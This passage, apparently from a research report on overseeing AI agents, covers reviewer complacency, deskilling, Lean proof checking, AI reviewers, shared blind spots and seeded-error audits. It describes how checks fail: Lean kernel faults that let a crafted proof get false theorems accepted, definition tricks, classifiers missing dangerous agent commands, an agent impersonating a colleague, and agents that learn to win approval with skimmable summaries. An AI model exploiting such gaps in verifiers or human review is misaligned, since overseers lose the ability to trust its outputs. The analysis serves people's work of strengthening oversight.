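A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

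Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this "cognitive forcing", for example by requiring people to make their own decision first or to wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown an explanation with the AI's answer, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. The method suits a diagnosis, where an engineer can write down a suspected cause before reading the agent's. It is harder to apply to a 2,000-line code change, since reaching an independent answer could mean redoing most of the work.

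### Does supervising agents wear away skill?

All these remedies depend on the reviewer knowing enough to recognise an error. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is unsurprising. If working with agents gradually makes people worse programmers, it should also make them worse at checking the agents.

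In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skills by using them, so someone who mostly watches will be out of practice in an emergency, when the task is likely to be harder than usual. Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor effectively, because even a motivated person can't keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

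Bainbridge's argument covers decisions as well as manual control. If a computer uses more information than a person can, or works faster, the operator can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Participants in the Microsoft studies did something close to this when they approved a reasonable-looking process. Bainbridge added that only the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand.

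Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are also concerned about developers using people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers tend to accept confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals may lead agents to produce more such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

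Some of the best evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during the procedure. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. Because the AI showed them where to look, the doctors may also have lost the habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise a growth.

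For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their manual flying skills were mostly intact, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for people who check agents' recommendations, because that work is mainly thinking.

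A person can also lose track of a situation without losing any skill. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then let it fail. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. The experiment was far too short for their skills to have faded. An engineer who struggles to take over from an agent may therefore need a better account of what it has done rather than retraining.

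There is little direct evidence on whether using software agents erodes people's skills. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", and Mitchell and colleagues cite several similar reports. They also cite a study that measured weaker connections in brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model, but that may show only that people were doing less of the work at the time. In the programming experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. That comparison could miss a loss of skill, since good programmers may also use agents more. Settling the question would take a study that follows the same people for months or years.

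One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions that the person has to follow. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The second round of the programming experiment gives the objection some support, because people got better at checking within a single session. But they had first learned which of their answers were wrong, which most users don't know.

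Better agents could make up for weaker reviewers. If an agent's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, the share of all recommendations that are wrong but approved falls from 8 to 3.5 percent. The organisation is better off on average, but worse off when the agent fails completely and someone has to do the job without it. Whether the loss of skill matters depends partly on how often that happens and how much harm an unchecked error can do.

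Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. This follows from the argument, but nobody appears to have tested whether it preserves the ability to check agents. Even half a day a week would take up 10 percent of an engineer's working time. Bainbridge had already suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in.

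## Which parts of the check a machine can do

Since people approve so many dangerous commands and overlook so many defects, it makes sense to give machines more of the checking. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass with a false claim. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests, physical measurements, expert human judgement and a model's opinion. Expert judgement ranks second to last partly because an agent can mislead an expert.

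| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it is new or important |
| Executable test or reproducer | The program behaved this way on this input | Whether other inputs behave differently, and whether a fault matters |
| Physical measurement | This sample had this property under these conditions | Why it did, and whether the result holds elsewhere |
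| Another model's opinion | The model found no error | Whether it missed one |

One piece of work may need several of these checks. An agent that designs computer chips can test its circuit by simulation, but may have only another model's opinion on the layout's quality. Ding and colleagues warn that a part that has passed a strong check can make the rest look more reliable than it is.

### How a proof checker works

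Suppose an agent has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone first writes the statement in Lean, defining "even" as twice some whole number. The agent supplies a proof: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number. Lean expands this into a complete record in which every step names the definition, rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows and that the record proves exactly the statement. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

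Only the kernel has to be reliable, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, their MIT lecture notes. The agent can be careless or even dishonest, because the kernel checks whatever the agent produces.

A proof can still rest on an assumption that mathematicians would not accept, so the next step is to have Lean list the proof's axioms. Most proofs need only three standard axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For an absurdly distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it included an extra axiom that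 amounts to trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If "even" were defined as twice any fraction, every whole number would count as even. The theorem about sums would then be true but worthless, and the kernel would still accept it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a more natural example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, forgetting that Lean counts zero as a natural number. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An agent trying to prove it would fail, which might reveal the mistake. But if the agent were also allowed to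 disprove it, it would return a valid one-line disproof of a statement the person didn't mean to write.

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot that error in seconds, but other statements are harder to check because they depend on long chains of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes over 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made it false.

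Sometimes the formal theorem is openly different from the main one in the paper. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not verified the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that it had, though a reader might assume so.

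The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. A correct formal proof establishes its theorem whatever the written proof contains, so the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to use the theorem. But someone who reads the written proof to learn the method is studying an argument that no machine has checked.

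Another question for the reader is whether anything satisfies the theorem's assumptions (VIASM 2026, a course held in Hanoi). If nothing does, the theorem is correct but applies to nothing.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A recent evaluation shows how far proof checking can replace human reading in deciding whether to accept a result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) covers 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for difficulty and interest, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean.

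A program called Comparator accepted or rejected each proof. It compiles the trusted statement and the agent's submission in separate sandboxes. The submission has to prove the identical statement, with the same underlying definitions and only the three standard axioms, and the kernel has to recheck the whole proof. These checks block tricks such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

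A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. The five models made 340 attempts in total, and nobody had to read a proof to score them. First Proof, a project that accepts proofs in ordinary prose, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions and would need them again for every new system.

Checking a proof this way costs very little, so almost all the cost of an accepted result comes from generating it. At $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate, each accepted result costs about $10,000. Astra resolved three more conjectures in further attempts with larger budgets. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 solved problems as of October 29, including those solved by others.

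People did much of their work before the agents started. Volunteers had already written Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures, and Bloom picked the best representation of the problem when there were several versions. Software wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. An earlier project shows why people need to check the statements. Its agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. Lean verified both proofs but can't check which meaning Erdős intended.

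People still have work to do after a proof passes. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's five solutions are correct, but write that they "have not yet been properly 'digested'". In one, the formal theorem states only that a certain slowly growing function exists. It took a reader to notice that the argument behind it appears to give an explicit function, which is more informative. Astra also disproved one conjecture six times, and Bloom had to compare the proofs to judge that they contained three distinct arguments.

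### Tests and reproducers

Most recommendations have no formal statement to prove, so the best available check is to run something. A passed test shows that the program did the right thing on that input. The billing code that ignored refunds passed its tests because none of them included a refund. Tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) describes a test program, published with a research paper, that seems to accept worse solutions as optimal and accepts results that aren't numbers.

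In security, running a reproducer shows whether a reported fault occurs. Within minutes, this would have exposed the invented crashes reported to curl in 2025. But curl's November batch came with 45 reproducers and contained only five vulnerabilities, because a fault can be real without being useful to an attacker.

Two faults in Lean's kernel illustrate the difference. The release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.32.1, dated July 22, describe a fault that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to do this, so the developers concluded that the fault created no new danger. Six days later they fixed another fault, found by Ramana Kumar, that also let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted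 by the kernel. This one worked even against Comparator, the recommended defence.

A demonstration of either fault would end the same way, with Lean accepting something false. To tell which fault is serious, a person has to know how people use Lean, what an attacker can already do, and which protections the fault bypasses. An agent can help gather those facts. A failed reproducer is even less conclusive, because the fault may appear only under conditions it didn't create.

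### Physical measurements

An agent can't easily get a bad recommendation past a measurement by arguing for it. Ding and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that made thin films for electronics, varying their composition and processing to improve how well they carried charge. The laboratory judged each film by an instrument reading, whatever the model had predicted. But a reading applies only to the film measured, and doesn't show that a rule that fits the tested films also holds for compositions outside the range the laboratory tried.

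It also doesn't test the agent's explanation. When two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked fibrosis in liver cells, the result supported the choice of drugs, but the agent could have picked them for a mistaken reason. That may not matter to a researcher who only needs a drug, but one who plans to use the same reasoning to find the next drug needs a separate experiment on the mechanism.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

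A model's opinion is the weakest check in the ranking and the easiest to apply, because a model can give one on anything. Udell, a professor at Stanford, leads an audit in which agents rebuild the experiments in published optimization papers and compare them with the authors' code. Each audit takes about 40 minutes. The first 50 produced 1,105 candidate findings. In one, a method reported as 2.5 times faster than a rival is only 1.32 times faster according to the paper's own data. Many of the findings come with calculations a reader can rerun, which makes them stronger than an opinion. But authors and experts have not yet judged the findings, so the share that are correct is unknown.

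Udell's talk also reports that experts confirmed 263 of 316 findings. This figure comes from *To Err Is Human*, not the Stanford audit. In that study, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. They took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, reviewed all 316 of its findings themselves, and confirmed 83.2 percent. Most of the mistakes were minor.

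That is a good result for anyone deciding whether to read the findings. But it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, because precision is calculated only from what the checker reported. The table shows how many mistakes the 60 papers would contain at three catch rates.

| If the checker catches | Real mistakes in the papers | Found | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 292 | 263 | 29 | 83.2% |
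| 60% | 438 | 263 | 175 | 83.2% |
| 30% | 877 | 263 | 614 | 83.2% |

Reviewing more of the reported findings would make the precision figure more exact but would never show which row is true. That requires knowing about some mistakes independently of the checker. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If it does equally well on natural mistakes, the middle row is the true one, and the checker missed about two mistakes for every three it found.

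Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through 11 AI reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and an editor would have to read them all. Their precision is unknown because nobody assessed whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right.

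AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave 22,977 papers an extra AI review. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4 percent agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. These are impressions rather than measured catch rates, but they suggest that an AI reviewer is more useful working alongside a human reviewer than replacing one.

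### Shared blind spots

Adding a second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of 1,000 wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, ten pass both (10 percent of 100), or 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same cases, all 100 pass, or 10 percent. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

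To calculate how often both checks miss an error, a team has to measure how the second check did on the cases the first one missed, because each check's own miss rate isn't enough.

In Litvak's results, the miss rates of the 11 reviewers ranged from 29 to 70 percent. If their misses were independent, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would be the product of their 11 miss rates, about 0.00015, so we would expect them all to miss about 0.015 of the 100 planted errors, effectively none. Instead, all 11 missed the same seven. Pooling was still worthwhile because it raised the catch rate from the best reviewer's 71 percent to 93 percent. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

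All seven of those errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. A twelfth AI reviewer would probably have missed it too. Checking the paper against a list of statements every paper must contain would have caught it, although that kind of check would miss most of the errors the models found.

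The same calculation works for the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts. The classifier caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands and missed 116. If the testers had stopped those as often as they stopped the others, they would have caught about 17. According to Anthropic, they caught six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

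Two checks are even less likely to fail independently when someone is trying to defeat both. Lean has a second, separately written checker called nanoda, which didn't have the fault that Kumar found. But nanoda had a different fault, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. An attacker can construct a proof that defeats two checkers even if they rarely fail on the same proof by accident. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 recommend updating both programs, and the developers plan to invest in more independent checkers.

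### Whether machines should take over approval

The case for replacing routine human approval rests on results like the 89 percent figure. When Willison asked two Anthropic employees how the company runs Claude Code safely, they said almost everyone there uses the classifier. One of them, Cat Wu, said that for the main risks it handles, such as data theft, the classifier leaves a danger "far lower than the average human reviewer" would. The testers' results support this, at least for people clicking through prompts, but they don't show that the classifier beats a careful engineer who knows the system.

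Mathematicians make a similar case for proof checkers. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result they use, so they already rely on other people's checking. When Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with the proof checker Lean. The team did this without fully understanding the proof, according to a presentation by the makers of Lean (2026).

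In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it. That standard is reasonable for understanding a theorem but too strict for deciding whether to use one, because the alternative to trusting Lean is usually trusting a few referees, who are less reliable than Lean's kernel.

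Others think machine checks will change what people do rather than make people unnecessary. Udell wants machines to rerun experiments and report discrepancies while people judge whether a result is important and whether an error is serious. The audits she proposes would give reviewers evidence and open questions but never a score. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making discoveries while mathematicians work to understand those discoveries and choose which questions to pursue next.

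These positions conflict less than they seem to, because every machine check depends on a decision that someone made beforehand, such as which statement to prove or which actions to block. Claude Code's classifier intervenes when an action looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and people had to choose those boundaries. Once they have chosen well, having a person approve each routine action adds very little, as the extra 0.6 percentage points show.

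The disagreement is about actions that stay within the boundaries but are wrong for reasons the machine can't detect. The same command to delete a table may be harmless in a test copy and disastrous in a live database. Anthropic still advises that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Because the testers added so little, a reviewer of such a change should check what the classifier has no information about, such as whether the backup can be restored or whether ticket sales open in an hour.

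## Deciding what people should check and testing whether the check works

Confirming that a backup can be restored may take half an hour, and a team can't spend that on every action its agents propose. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × catch rate × loss prevented > cost of the check + expected loss from wrong rejections

Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $10,000, and each check costs $30. Leaving aside wrong rejections for now, a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of $200 per action, so a check breaks even if it catches 15 percent of errors. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, a check would save $27, which is less than it costs. At the classifier's rate of 89 percent, it would save $178.

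Wrong rejections raise that threshold. If the reviewer rejects 10 percent of the right actions, and each rejection costs $200 in delay and rework, the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.10 × $200, or $19.60 per action. The check then has to save $49.60 per action to break even, so the reviewer has to catch about 25 percent of the wrong actions.

The value of a second check depends on the errors the first one misses. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, worth a little over $1 per action here.

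A team that doesn't know its error rate can still use the rule by assuming a rate and working out how much an error would have to cost to justify the check. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, a $30 check on each action is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $60,000. An error might cost that much in a payment system, but probably not on an internal test server.

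### Actions that people can undo

If the team can undo a wrong action for $200, a check can't save more than $200. Even the check that catches 89 percent of wrong actions is worth only $3.56 per action. If a wrong action could destroy $1 million of unrecoverable data, the check that catches 13.6 percent is worth $2,720 per action. But it would still miss most of the wrong actions, so the team should look for a better one. A check that caught 90 percent would be worth $18,000 per action, enough to pay several people to spend a day on each check.

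Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. Suppose the team notices 95 percent of wrong actions and undoes each for $200, while the other 5 percent cost $10,000 each. The average loss per wrong action is $690, and almost three quarters of it comes from unnoticed mistakes. The 89 percent check is worth about $12, which is still less than it costs. Better monitoring might be worth its cost, because noticing 99 percent of wrong actions would reduce the average loss to $298.

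Restoring an agent to an earlier state often doesn't undo its mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would have left the account with the wrong name.

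A team should therefore try reversing an action before exempting it from review. Zhu and Cai similarly propose that agents in general be allowed to do more only where there is evidence of failure detection and safe recovery, among other things.

### Checking everything, sampling, and referral by risk

The rule can also compare ways of choosing what to check. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a week, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors in the actions they check. Errors and checks cost the same as before. A risk score picks out 200 actions, including 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

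| What people check | Checks per week | Cost | Errors stopped | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | $30,000 | 6 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| A random 10% | 100 | $3,000 | 0.6 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| The riskiest 20% | 200 | $6,000 | 4.2 | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| The riskiest 20% and a random 5% of the rest | 240 | $7,200 | 4.29 | $42,900 | $35,700 |

Checking everything stops the most errors, but referral by risk score saves the most money. The 800 actions with low scores contain only six errors, so checking one of these actions costs $30 but saves only $22.50 on average. If reviewers caught 60 percent of errors, each check would save $45 on average, and checking everything would save more money than referral by risk score.

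The saving from referral depends on how well the score identifies errors. If the errors were spread evenly, the 200 referred actions would contain only four of them, and the net saving would fall to $6,000. With referral alone, nobody would discover the problem, because nobody checks the actions with low scores. Checking a random 5 percent of those actions costs $300 a week more than it saves, but it gives the team a chance to discover the problem. That may take a while, since reviewers would find an error in the sample only about once every 11 weeks.

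Some companies already combine confidence ratings with random sampling to decide what people check. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Two of them had a model rate its confidence in each response, sent the low-confidence cases to experts, and sampled some of the others at random.

### A trial of referral in breast screening

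The best test of using risk scores to allocate human attention comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to screening in which an AI scored each examination for risk. The AI sent the examinations with the highest risk to two radiologists and the rest to one. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent went to one radiologist.

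*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers diagnosed later, which made it possible to calculate the catch rate.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
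|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls that found no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and screening found more cancers with practically the same number of false alarms. It found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 under the standard method. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The result does rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was the trial's aim.

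These results can't be attributed to the allocation alone, because the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. A trial would have to test the score without the highlighting to separate the two effects. This trial also kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so it doesn't show that low-risk cases can go without a human check. But it does show that a second reader for every examination was a poor use of radiologists' time compared with this system.

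### Two agents with the same accuracy

An agent's own confidence can serve as a risk score for its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

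Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent accuracy with human help, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 percent of its cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6 percent, or 96 fewer per 1,000 cases.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong verdict at random, it was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. A coin flip would give 50 percent. The overall result depends on both the verdicts that nobody reviews and those that someone does:

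share right = share unreviewed × accuracy of those + share reviewed × accuracy after review

The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84 percent of the cases it did not send to review, and GPT-5.4 in 78 percent. With reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy is 86 and 83 percent. Both are well above the target because the researchers required the lower end of a 95 percent confidence range to reach 76 percent. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9 percent of its cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2 percent, but it failed the test because the lower end of its range was 72.5 percent.

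An agent that uses only a few confidence levels gives the team few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Having so few levels can also distort comparisons between agents at a single target, so the difference of almost ten points between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 could be larger or smaller at a different target.

The reviewers' 90 percent accuracy was an assumption. If they were right only 80 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 would have to send 68.8 percent of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 would have to send 41.6 percent. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated that the original thresholds would keep working only if reviewers were at least about 68 percent accurate for Sonnet 5 and 81 percent accurate for GPT-5.4. A team can test whether its own reviewers meet such a minimum.

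### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Real errors are often too rare for a quick test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that after the first 80,033 women in the Swedish trial, the difference in cancers found was still not statistically significant. An auditor can get an answer sooner by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) among an agent's real recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop.

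Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code with silent defects and distinguished how thorough the programmers thought they were, what they did, and whether their checking worked. Surveys can measure how thorough reviewers feel, and activity logs can show what they do, but an audit also has to establish whether they catch errors.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made before, and reviewers shouldn't know which errors were seeded. The auditor must also ensure that approving one does no harm, for instance by changing only the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment. Telling staff that audits take place and showing them afterwards what they missed is fairer to them and gives them feedback they seldom get from ordinary work.

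People notice errors more readily when errors are common, so an audit with too many seeded errors will make the check look better than it is. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 20 are wrong, adding five seeded errors barely changes how often reviewers encounter a mistake. But at five a week, testing reviewers on 100 seeded errors takes 20 weeks.

A rough 95 percent range around the measured catch rate is:

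catch rate ± 2 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number planted)

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 80 percent and the range is about 69 to 91 percent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74 to 86 percent, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many errors. The formula gives a range of about 11.5 to 15.7 percent for the 143 of 1,053 commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. In the $30 example, a check by those testers would be worth between $23 and $31, so even an experiment that large isn't quite enough to show whether the check would pay for itself.

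The formula breaks down when reviewers miss nothing, because it then gives a range of zero. Suppose the true miss rate is m. The chance of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − m)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3 ÷ n. A reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors could still be missing about 10 percent of errors. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a reviewer would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

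This assumes that each error is a separate test. If the 300 errors are variations on five mistakes, the audit has tested reviewers on little more than five. Chatrath and colleagues likewise don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases. Combining the results of ten reviewers can also hide one who catches nothing, so the auditor should look at each person's results, even though the individual ranges will be wide.

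### Rechecking a sample

Seeded errors test only for the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. To find other kinds, a second person can recheck a random sample of decisions without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The sample should include rejections, since the decision rule also depends on how many good recommendations reviewers turn down.

Suppose a week's log contains 970 approvals and 30 rejections. The second person rechecks all the rejections and finds that six were justified, then rechecks 200 randomly chosen approvals and finds that three were wrong. That suggests about 15 wrong approvals among all 970, so the estimated catch rate is 6 out of 21 wrong recommendations, or 29 percent. But with a sample of 200, the actual number of wrong approvals could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 42, which would put the catch rate between 13 and 67 percent. Rechecking is better at revealing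 unexpected kinds of error than at measuring the catch rate precisely.

The second person can be wrong too. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested how consistently six clinicians judged the urgency of cases from patients monitored remotely. When they regraded 20 of their own cases, they gave the same grade 75.8 percent of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 55 to 95 percent. Any two clinicians agreed on 59.7 percent of cases. If a recheck produced that much disagreement, the team would be wrong to count every difference as an error by the first reviewer. The team needs a way to settle the differences, preferably a test such as running the code.

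### Records that give an early warning

Between audits, a team can track the time per item, the rejection rate and the backlog. None of these measures the catch rate, but a sudden change in one is a good reason to run an audit early.

The time a reviewer spends on each item is most useful when it is impossibly short. A 500-word request takes about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it after five seconds can't have read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the request, since they may have been doing something else.

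The rejection rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers catch. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 0.1 percent of all recommendations, they catch at most 5 percent of the errors. A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that approvals become more common both when a system improves and when approving becomes routine. It argues that once operators approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. It recommends recording each rejection and the reason for it.

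The same paper describes officers whose workload depends on how fast the system produces recommendations, so they have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. As a backlog approaches the team's capacity, waits grow sharply and reviewers have a reason to hurry. Comparing the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch on busy and quiet days would show whether they do.

### What organisations measure now

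Few organisations seem to have figures like these. Besides the interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent relied on people to judge whether outputs were correct. Of the 60 who answered one about autonomy, 68 percent had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

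The survey recorded which evaluation methods teams used, so it doesn't show how many errors human evaluators catch. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams lacked a set of test cases with known answers, a set that would have been an easy source of seeded errors. Some teams also learn about mistakes very late. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, finds out about errors through financial losses or delays for patients.

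The figures date from 2025, many of the respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and agents have since become much more capable. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

Disclosure is also uneven in AI research. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues coded, 21 (88 percent) had at least one point where a person took part, but often that person only supplied the topic or a template. Sixteen systems (67 percent) came with an explanation of how the reported results were selected. An outsider needs this explanation because a success picked from 50 attempts is weaker evidence than a success on the only attempt. Nine of the systems used their results to decide what to do next. Only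 one of those nine used an outside check, a physical measurement, to guide that decision, and that system predates language-model agents.

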